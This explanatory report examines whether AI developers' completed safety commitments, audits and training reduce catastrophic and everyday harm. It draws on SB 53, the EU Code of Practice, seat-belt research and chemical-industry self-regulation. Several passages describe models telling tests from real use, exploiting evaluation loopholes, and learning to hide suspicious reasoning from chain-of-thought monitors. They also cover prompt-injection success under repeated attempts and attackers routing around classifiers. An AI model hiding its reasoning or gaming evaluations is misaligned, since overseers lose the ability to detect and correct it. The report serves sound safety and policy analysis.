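# Do completed safety commitments and staff training at AI developers reduce catastrophic and everyday risk?

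## What AI developers promise, and what counts as finished

Companies that build large AI models publish lists of the safety measures they intend to take, and later report on those they have taken. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, bring in outsiders to test them again, write policies on when a model needs stronger protection, and tell employees how to report concerns. Since 2023 governments have encouraged this work, and California and the European Union have begun to require parts of it. A separate question is whether it reduces the risk of rare disasters that could kill many people and the ordinary harm that users of AI products already experience.

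A developer calling an item "completed" does not settle whether it reduces risk, because the word covers very different kinds of work. It can mean that someone wrote a report. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, released in February 2025 ahead of a summit in Paris, lists the system cards (documents that describe a model's test results and limitations) OpenAI had published for DALL·E 3, GPT-4o, o1 and other systems. It can also mean that someone built a tool. The same update describes C2PA metadata, a label recording which software made an image or video, which OpenAI added to everything DALL·E 3 and Sora produced. Anyone can check that the label exists, but OpenAI claims only that it serves as a signal of trust where "non-adversarial users" leave it in the file, which excludes forgers.

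"Completed" can mean that employees attended a course, though a good example from an AI developer is hard to find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several courses on its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety practices last updated in July 2026. These courses are for teachers, students, non-profits and small businesses rather than Anthropic's own employees.

Last, the word can mean that a danger has shrunk. The closest claim on Anthropic's page is about its newest Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak against them, meaning one trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers. This self-reported result concerns how well the classifiers resist being bypassed. Anthropic does not say how many attacks, if any, they have prevented.

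### The terms

A *commitment* is a developer's public statement that it will take a specific safety measure, whether or not a law requires it. A *completed action* is a measure that the developer, or someone checking it, reports as done. An *output* is what the work produces, such as a report or a trained employee, and an *outcome* is a change in harm. Developers' progress reports list almost only outputs. This isn't necessarily evasion, since developers can easily document an output such as a system card, but an attack that never happened leaves no record.

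An *audit* is a check of a developer's claims or practices by people who do not answer to the developer. An audit's scope matters as much as its independence. Anthropic's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, shows that an assessor has examined how the company organises its work. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, have tested Anthropic's models themselves. Red-teaming, which means trying to defeat a safeguard to find its faults, can be part of an audit if the attackers are independent, but developers also do much of it with their own staff.

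*Staff training is* organised instruction meant to change what employees recognise as a danger, what they do about it and whom they tell. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the state's law on the largest AI developers, and it does not require them to train anyone. They must only notify certain employees of their rights as whistleblowers, for instance with a poster in the workplace or a yearly letter that each of them acknowledges. This covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may never see the notice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's guide for companies at the frontier of AI, goes somewhat further. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain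 the company's safety policy to staff, and anonymous surveys showing that staff understand the policy and feel able to raise concerns. A survey of understanding is better evidence than an attendance sheet, but it does not measure outcomes.

*Everyday risk* is harm that occurs often enough to count, such as bad advice to a user in crisis, fraud or a privacy breach. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of rare events with mass casualties or very large damage, from misuse of AI or from AI systems acting outside human control. For legal purposes the California Legislature drew the line at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

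- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

So a chatbot that gave dangerous advice to a thousand suicidal people, in a thousand separate conversations, would do enormous harm and still fall outside the definition. The European rules (Samwald and colleagues) also cover harm to a single person. They require a company to report a death within ten days of learning that its model's involvement led to the death, and serious harm to a person's health within fifteen.

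### Where the promises come from, and which of them bind

In July 2023 the White House announced the first large set of commitments, made voluntarily by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

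The next commitments came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, names sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government (2024) had added further names by February 2025. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. The text describes the commitments as voluntary, contains no penalty and names nobody to judge a breach. Companies may change their approach if they publish the reasons. The signatories also agreed to demonstrate that they were developing AI responsibly by publishing a document, which matters for the rest of this report because the agreement treats an output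 as proof of conduct.

That document is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, so the Seoul text partly committed other companies to what these two already did. The promises in these frameworks are conditional. Under OpenAI's framework as it stood in February 2025, the company could release a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below, and could continue to develop one only if the score was "high" or below. An outsider with access to the scores could check a rule like that. OpenAI was already revising the framework at the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve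 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

California's SB 53 changed the legal standing of these documents when it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies most fully to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. If it breaks its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Falsely reporting an item as completed can therefore itself violate the law,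 at least if the item is part of the framework.

Only the state's Attorney General can bring such a case. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. The developer also chooses most of the standards it must meet. It sets its own thresholds and may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Earlier drafts were stricter. One California Assembly analysis describes yearly third-party compliance audits from 2030, which the final text lacks, and another records that the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million.

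Developers have responded by splitting their promises between two documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal duties, and says that the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI (2026) published a similar Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The Attorney General therefore probably cannot enforce the more ambitious promises. Dropping one probably would not be grounds for legal action, but lying about one might be, because SB 53 also forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general.

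*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law's effect (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). By then, the law already faced a federal executive order that discourages state regulation of AI.

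The EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks that come with such models. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the Code a voluntary tool and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and measures that went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements in another way.

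A signatory undertakes to create a framework, implement it and keep it up to date. Once a model is on the market, the signatory must review its own adherence at least once a year, including any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. It may withdraw at any time. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but according to Skadden (2025), a law firm, the European Commission treats it as a relevant factor when it sets fines. The Commission's *General FAQ* also promises signatories increased trust and warns other companies that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

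Those fines became possible on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* puts them at up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office can also demand access to a model, require safeguards or ask a provider to withdraw the model from the market. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold at which California counts a developer as large, the maximum EU fine would be $15 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its stronger powers only if those fail.

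### Four answers

People can draw four different conclusions from the same list of completed actions. They don't have to apply one conclusion to the whole list, since a classifier and a yearly course may well deserve different ones.

**Developers hold that finished work lowers risk.** OpenAI argues that because it scores each severe risk before and after it applies safeguards, it can "verify that our interventions reduce risk to acceptable levels" before release. Restricted access keeps a dangerous ability away from most people, refusals and monitoring stop some of those who get through, and the monitoring teams pass what they learn to the teams that build the next model. The argument depends mostly on whether the scores track danger outside the test. If they do, each finished item removes a little of that danger.

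**Some people think safety commitments are mostly symbolic.** Sociologists use the term *symbolic compliance* for a company that adopts a policy or structure that satisfies observers but doesn't change daily work. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter by current and former OpenAI employees, expresses a similar worry. As quoted in a California Assembly analysis, the letter says that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, that specially designed corporate structures will not change this, and that the companies have only weak obligations to share what they know about risk. People who hold this view can also point to an April 2024 Politico report, cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, that three of the four developers that had agreed to let the UK's institute test models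 before release had not yet done so.

**Completed commitments and training help with common harms but hardly with disasters.** On this view, the difference is feedback. If a product gives bad advice to people in crisis, the developer can count the cases, change the model and count again to see whether the change worked. Developers can't do this for an engineered pandemic, so they have to rely on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore be equally diligent about both kinds of risk and make progress only on common harms.

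**It can raise risk by giving false assurance.** A developer whose tests find nothing releases a model it would otherwise have held back, and Bengio and colleagues warn that tests could miss dangerous capabilities. Regulators can make a similar mistake. The European Commission extends more trust to companies that adhere to the Code and expects to question the others more closely. This is sensible if adherence goes with safer models, but if it doesn't, the AI Office will ask too few questions of some companies that need close scrutiny.

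## How to judge whether a finished action lowered a risk

Judging which of these four views fits a particular safeguard requires following it through five steps: promise, action, coverage, effectiveness and harm. For example, a developer might promise to stop criminals from writing scam messages with its chatbot, then build a classifier and report the item as completed. The classifier runs on some share of the chatbot's conversations (its *coverage*) and stops some share of the scam requests in those conversations (its *effectiveness*). The number of people who lose money to scams can change only if the classifier stops some of these requests, and even then it may not, because the criminals can use another chatbot.

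Progress reports tend to stop at the second step. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, treats the later steps as an open problem. Outsiders have few ways to assess a safeguard that a developer reports as implemented, and companies may have little incentive to grant the access needed for a proper study. One of the paper's suggestions is to start from the harm and trace abusive material already in circulation back to the models that made it.

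Developers' own plans for checking can be vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 50% for its evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. The developer describes sensible checks, such as having red-teamers build a deliberately hostile AI agent and measure how much of its bad behaviour the monitors catch, but presents them only as "possible examples" of what it could consider.

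### From coverage and effectiveness to harm

Suppose a product causes H0 harmful incidents a year before the developer acts. The expected number afterwards is

H1 = H0 × g × (1 − c × e)

where g is the growth in use, c is coverage and e is effectiveness. Start with 100 incidents a year. A classifier that runs on 80% of conversations and stops 90% of the harmful requests there removes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the harm. How many incidents remain depends on how much the product has grown.

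| Use of the product | Incidents without the classifier | Incidents with it | Incidents avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 28 | 72 |
| Doubled | 200 | 56 | 144 |
| Quadrupled | 400 | 112 | 288 |

If use quadruples, incidents rise from 100 to 112, although the classifier works as well as it did at the start. The classifier hasn't failed, because it prevented 288 other incidents, but the public still suffers more harm than before. Outsiders need both the number of incidents and the number of conversations to tell whether a rise in incidents comes from a worse classifier or from more use.

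The formula also helps a developer decide what to improve. If use stays constant, a perfect classifier on the same 80% of conversations would leave 20 incidents, while extending the existing classifier to all conversations would leave 10.

American seat belt laws allow a test of this arithmetic because researchers measured belt use as well as deaths. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), collected data on both in every state from 1983 to 1997. Where no law existed, about 30% of people in front seats wore belts. Primary enforcement laws, which let the police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which the police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else, raised it by about 11. The two kinds of law would look the same on a list of completed safety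 measures, even though one raised belt use about twice as much as the other.

Laboratory evidence suggested that a seat belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If so, raising use from 30% to 52% should cut their deaths by 10% to 13%. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that primary laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. The federal government overestimated by more, expecting 5,536 fewer deaths a year if national belt use rose from 68% to 90%, whereas Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000.

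Part of the shortfall may arise because cautious drivers are more likely to buckle up. Cohen and Einav cite several studies in which cautious people were more likely to obey the law, and these people were already less likely to crash. A law that gets half of all drivers to buckle up can therefore address much less than half of the danger. For the same reason, an AI developer that multiplies a safeguard's test results by the share of traffic the safeguard covers will probably overestimate its effect.

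Effectiveness is harder to define for a chatbot than for a seat belt, because people may disagree on whether an answer was harmful. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports an experiment in which attackers broke through the defences of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 40% of attempts by the usual technical measure. A single annotator checked whether the answers contained anything that could cause real harm and put the figure at 0%, but other graders put it between 1.9% and 11.6%. According to the paper, there is no agreed definition of "actionable harm". A developer and its critics could therefore honestly report very different values of e for the same safeguard.

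### How much of the improvement the promise caused

A commitment deserves credit only for the improvement that would not have happened without it. That share of the improvement is its *additionality*. The Seoul commitments, for example, deserve little credit for Anthropic's safety framework, because the framework is older. Suppose there was a 75% chance that the developer would have built the same classifier anyway, because customers wanted it or a law required it. Additionality is then 0.25, and at constant use the commitment prevented an expected 0.25 × 72 = 18 incidents. The classifier still prevented all 72, which is the relevant number when deciding whether to keep it. The 18 matters when deciding whether to ask for more commitments.

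Comparing developers that made a promise with developers that did not is usually a poor way to estimate additionality, because of a *selection effect*. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire cars with airbags and antilock brakes. These drivers would have had fewer serious accidents in any car, so simply comparing cars with and without airbags overstates how much the airbags helped.

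The bias can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Cohen and Einav point out that people are more likely to buckle up when an accident is likely, and studies that did not adjust for this made seat belts look useless or even harmful. A developer might likewise add a safeguard because its newest model is unusually dangerous, and then have more incidents than a rival with a weaker model and no safeguard.

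### Attackers look for the gap

The estimate of 28 remaining incidents in the example depends on harmful requests being spread evenly across all conversations. This is a reasonable approximation for people in crisis, who ask for advice wherever they are already chatting. But someone who wants to do harm will look for a way into the 20% of conversations that the classifier doesn't cover, perhaps through an older model or a service for programmers.

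Suppose that half of the 100 attempts come from people who can find the gap. All 50 of those succeed, as do 28% of the other 50, or 14, so there are 64 incidents instead of 28. The average also doesn't show who got through. The people who can find a gap are probably the more capable half, so judging a gap in a classifier that screens for biological weapons by its share of traffic would greatly understate its importance.

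A safeguard can also fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 90% of single attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that prompt injection attacks, which use crafted inputs to get around safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, that result would fit a safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts. A developer could truthfully advertise the 93% even though about half of the attackers who tried ten times succeeded. The success rate had been falling over the period, and newer models may do better, but a single-attempt figure is still a poor guide to how well a safeguard stops determined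 attackers.

Developers stack several safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Two classifiers that each let through 28% of harmful requests would together let through only 8% if their misses were independent. If both skip the same 20% of conversations, they would together let through about 21%, so the second classifier would help much less. Bengio and colleagues also describe attacks that researchers designed to break each layer in turn.

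Some of the burden of a safety control falls on people who pose no threat. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which is about AI in scientific peer review, warns that sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while ordinary users are still affected by its errors. The same could happen with a chatbot's classifier. It might block a nurse who asks about lethal doses, while a poisoner gets an answer by rephrasing the question. If the classifier blocked the poisoner's first attempt, an evaluation that counts only blocked requests would record both refusals as successes.

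### Safeguards change behaviour

Ordinary users may also take more risks once they feel protected. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and most of the evidence comes from cars. American rules introduced in 1966 required seat belts and other safety devices in every new vehicle. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded to this protection by taking more risks. He estimated that the rules led to more accidents but less harmful ones, and left the number of drivers killed about the same.

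Peltzman has since called that study "primitive" and said that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the idea. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he says that his critics accept that people offset safety rules to some degree and dispute only how much.

Most later work on cars finds a smaller offset than he did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset but concluded that the devices' engineering benefits were much larger. Cohen and Einav looked at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt in someone else's car cannot protect these people, so more of them should have died if belts made drivers careless, but the study found no significant increase. Anderson and colleagues found no significant increase in their main estimates either.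 When they weighted states by population, however, the upgrade from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of their four models.

The strongest support for a full offset comes from Winston and colleagues, who followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. Engineers had predicted that airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20% and of death by up to 40%. Winston and colleagues found no significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had offset the added safety by driving faster, but they had no data on speed. Their sample also included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. A 20% reduction would have prevented about three of these, a difference that could easily be lost in random variation. The result for collisions deserves more weight because the sample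 included more than 600 minor accidents.

Outside cars the findings are mixed:

- Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and went to restaurants more often. Whether this cancelled the benefit of the masks remained unclear.
- *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews research on cycle helmets. In one study helmets had no effect on speed, while in another they made men ride faster but not women.
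- *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China* describes a model in which even complete risk compensation lowered the share of infections averted only from 23% to 18%.

A strong safeguard can still reduce harm even if people take more risks because they feel safe. If they behave k times as dangerously, the remaining harm is also k times as large. In the example, 28% of the harm gets through, so k would have to reach 1/0.28, or about 3.6, to cancel the classifier's benefit. If a safeguard removes only 10% of the harm, people need to behave only about 11% more dangerously to cancel its benefit. A course or a warning label may well be that weak, so risk compensation is a bigger worry for them than for a good classifier.

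AI developers, like their users, can respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. Developers can do so on a larger scale, because a safeguard may be the reason they release a more dangerous model. According to the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protections that year after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

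Suppose the old model causes 10 units of expected harm, and the new one would cause 100 without the classifier but causes 28 with it. The classifier prevented 72 units if the developer would have released the new model anyway. If the developer would otherwise have kept the old model, the classifier made 18 additional units possible. The second comparison is sometimes the right one under OpenAI's release rule, which depends on the risk after safeguards.

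Some developers instead assess a new model by its *marginal risk*, Bengio and colleagues' term for how much it adds to the danger from existing models and technologies. This is partly reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every company uses its rivals' latest release as the baseline, each new model can seem to add little danger while the total keeps growing.

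### Counting what almost never happens

Seat belt researchers can argue about effects of a few percent because about 35,000 people died in American cars each year during the period they studied. Nobody has data like that on AI catastrophes, and a record with no catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* describes a rule that Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

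The same rule works for years. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is exp(−rn). This chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would produce at least one catastrophe with more than 95% probability. A developer with no catastrophes in five years has therefore shown only that its rate is below 0.6 a year. To show from the record alone that it causes less than one catastrophe a century, it would need 300 years without one, and its models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

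Makers of self-driving cars face a milder version of the problem. The American fatality rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a maker would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the fatality rate) to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND Corporation study behind the 275-million-mile figure, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety.

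Miles are at least a sensible unit for measuring driving risk. An AI developer could get a very large sample by counting conversations instead of years, but a billion requests for recipes provide almost no evidence about what happens when one person tries to make a pathogen.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting with an explicit estimate based on all available information, then updating it with the record. They also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious best guess, because this can lead to poor decisions later. In the example above, it would mean planning for a catastrophe every 20 months.

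Experts might instead start with an estimate of 1% a year, and be about as sure of it as if they had seen one catastrophe in 100 years. Five years without a catastrophe would then lower their estimate only to 1 in 105, or about 0.95%. The new estimate depends almost entirely on how the experts arrived at 1%, so the argument has to be about that.

Proving that a safeguard *changed* the rate is harder still. Suppose a commitment really does halve the rate of some harm, and we compare two periods of equal length, one before and one after. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, we need roughly

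√2 × (√before − √after) ≥ 2.8

where "before" and "after" are the expected numbers of events. With a halved rate, this works out at about 46 events before and 23 after. A reduction of 10% would need about 1,490 before and 1,340 after.

A chatbot with 46 documented cases of dangerous advice a month can meet the requirement for detecting a halved rate with one month of data before the commitment and one month after. The real requirement is somewhat higher because incidents tend to cluster. The comparison also fails if reporting changes at the same time. For example, a commitment that makes complaints easier to file may raise the number of complaints while harm falls. A careful analyst can often correct for these problems. For a catastrophe that happens once in ten years, the same test would take 460 years of data before the commitment and another 460 after it.

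### What a report of completion proves

Without a usable count of disasters, people fall back on the evidence they do have, which is mostly reports that developers have finished things. Suppose that 95% of effective safety programmes report completion and that 80% of ineffective ones do too, since almost anyone can finish a document or hold a course. Someone who thinks a programme has a 50% chance of being effective then reads that it is complete. The new probability is

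0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 54%

Knowing that a programme was finished gives the reader almost no information about whether it works. The percentages are only an illustration, but the result will be similar whenever ineffective programmes are nearly as easy to finish as effective ones.

A missing report is much more informative than a report of completion. 5% of effective programmes fail to report completion, compared with 20% of ineffective ones, so a missing report lowers the probability that a programme is effective from 50% to 20%. Lists of completed actions are therefore better for spotting developers that do too little than for identifying those that do enough. Ten reports of completion would raise the probability to 85% if they were independent, but reports from one company are not, because they share the same managers, incentives and definition of "completed".

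### Evidence that can stand in for a count of disasters

Evidence that a safeguard works is stronger when an ineffective safeguard would be unlikely to produce it. For example, if 90% of effective safeguards and 30% of ineffective ones pass a test, a pass raises a 50% belief that a safeguard works to 75%. By this standard, the best evidence comes from randomised or staggered introduction of a safeguard, followed by planted faults, drills, near misses, red-teaming and structured safety arguments. This ranking is a judgement, and a well-run drill provides better evidence than a badly designed experiment.

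All of these measures become less reliable once people have a reason to score well on them. This can happen in AI training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. But if developers also train a model on what the monitor finds, the model may learn to hide the suspicious reasoning while still behaving badly, according to the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues. The monitor then reports fewer problems, but the developer can no longer use it to detect those that remain.

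**Randomised or staggered introduction.** A developer can switch on a new safeguard for a random half of its users and compare the two halves. Or it can introduce the safeguard in different places at different times, as American states did with seat belt laws. Anderson and colleagues could check that deaths in states with and without primary laws had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more credible that the laws caused the later drop. But such results can be fragile. The apparent effect of secondary laws shrank and lost its statistical significance when they used a newer method that allows for effects that differ between states and over time.

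This approach measures harm directly, so it suits everyday risk best. For catastrophic risk, a developer would have to use a substitute outcome, such as how often users obtain dangerous instructions. If attackers move from protected accounts to unprotected ones, harm shifts into the comparison group and the safeguard looks more effective than it is. A developer that wants a good result can also start with the easiest users or choose the outcome after seeing the data.

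**Planted faults.** Testers slip known dangerous requests into live traffic and count how many the safeguard catches. If they spread the requests over every route into the model, they measure both coverage and effectiveness, which a laboratory test of the classifier alone cannot do. By the rule of three, if the safeguard catches all of 100 planted requests, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of similar requests, though real attackers may send different ones. When the catch rate becomes a target, engineers tune the safeguard to the planted examples, or staff learn to recognise them. AI models can also tell tests from real use, so planted requests have to look real to both the model and the people monitoring it.

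Safeguards often depend on a person to notice an alarm, understand it and shut something down, and a drill tests whether that person does so in time. The developer that received 50% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* mentions a version of this test, in which studies would show that trained users reliably act on a monitor's warnings before significant harm occurs. Unannounced drills at inconvenient hours are good evidence. If managers' bonuses depend on the results, they soon schedule drills at convenient hours and tell everyone in advance, so the drills measure how well staff have rehearsed.

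**Near misses** are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment without doing damage. They happen in real operations, and far more often than disasters, so a developer may collect enough of them to detect a change. However, a rising number can mean more danger or more honest reporting. Setting a target for fewer near misses does more harm than good, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting them.

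The near misses counted must also be of a kind that could lead to the disaster in question. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had relied on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, though such injuries are mostly unrelated to explosions. AI developers have barely begun to connect incidents with the disasters they could lead to. Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found even leading firms often had no system for linking actual incidents to their safety documentation.

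A successful red-team attack is the best proof that a vulnerability exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none. According to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, red teams often miss bugs, especially when their access or resources are limited, and their results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Red-teaming also does not measure how often real users will find a vulnerability. A developer that wants a clean report can hire less skilled attackers, give them only a week, or block the specific attacks they found without fixing the underlying weakness. A report that "red-teaming found no serious problems" should state how many skilled people tried, for how long and with what access.

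**Structured safety arguments.** Aviation and nuclear engineers write *safety cases*, which set out a claim that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, the reasons for the claim and the evidence for each reason. Several AI developers now refer to them in their frameworks. They come last here because they produce no new evidence, but when a danger can't be tested safely, a safety case may be the only way to combine the other kinds of evidence. Critics can also use it to see which premise to challenge.

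A company that writes a safety case to obtain permission for a release will tend to collect supporting evidence and neglect the rest. In an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which Bengio and colleagues cite in the 2025 update, few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. A reader of a safety case should look first for its least-tested premise. In a case about engineered pandemics, this will probably be the premise about what a determined attacker cannot do.

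## Formal commitments and certified safety systems in other industries

Chemical companies, factories and hospitals adopted formal safety commitments long before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to study the results. None of these industries closely resembles AI development, but their record gives a rough idea of how often completed safety measures are associated with less harm, and of what else has to be in place when they are.

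### How a commitment should change work

Suppose a factory manager signs a pledge to reduce hand injuries. The pledge starts to matter only when the company sets a goal, names a person who has to explain a miss, records every injury, and reviews the records closely enough to notice that most injuries happen at one machine. Someone then has to buy a guard for that machine. The manager has a reason to make sure this happens if the company can lose a customer or a certificate for doing nothing.

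A *certified management system* turns these steps into a standard. OHSAS 18001, the basis for the newer ISO 45001, was a widely used standard for worker safety. An outside certifier visits the company, checks that it has the required procedures and issues a certificate. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the same type. These standards prescribe procedures and largely leave the level of safety to the company, so a fairly dangerous factory can hold a certificate if it identifies its hazards, sets goals and reviews its progress.

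Sociologists have long expected such systems to become disconnected from daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper. These structures often interfere with the work, so managers keep the two separate. They comply symbolically, without anyone having to lie, by maintaining the policy for visitors while employees work as before.

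Vague laws encourage symbolic compliance. American civil rights law banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) describes how employers responded by creating special offices and procedures. Outsiders can see that an office exists much more easily than they can tell whether promotions are fair, so the office becomes the evidence of compliance. California's SB 53 leaves AI developers similar room to decide how to comply.

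Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish policies that nobody carries out from policies that people carry out faithfully but that do little to achieve their goal. For an AI safeguard, this is the difference between low coverage and low effectiveness. An inspector can detect an unused policy by asking to see it in use, but needs data on harm to detect an ineffective one.

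### Responsible Care

In the 1980s the American chemical industry had a bad reputation, largely because of accidents such as the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, and required all its members to adopt it.

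Responsible Care contained ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for poor implementation.

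King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from a federal inventory to which factories must report their toxic emissions, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

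The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same industry. This is the reverse of the selection effect among drivers, where careful people bought the safer cars. A company with a poor record has more to gain from a respectable label, and nobody stopped such companies from joining.

After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 points a year. This gap was statistically significant but small, given that the standard deviation of yearly change was 0.40 points. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined late or left early. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

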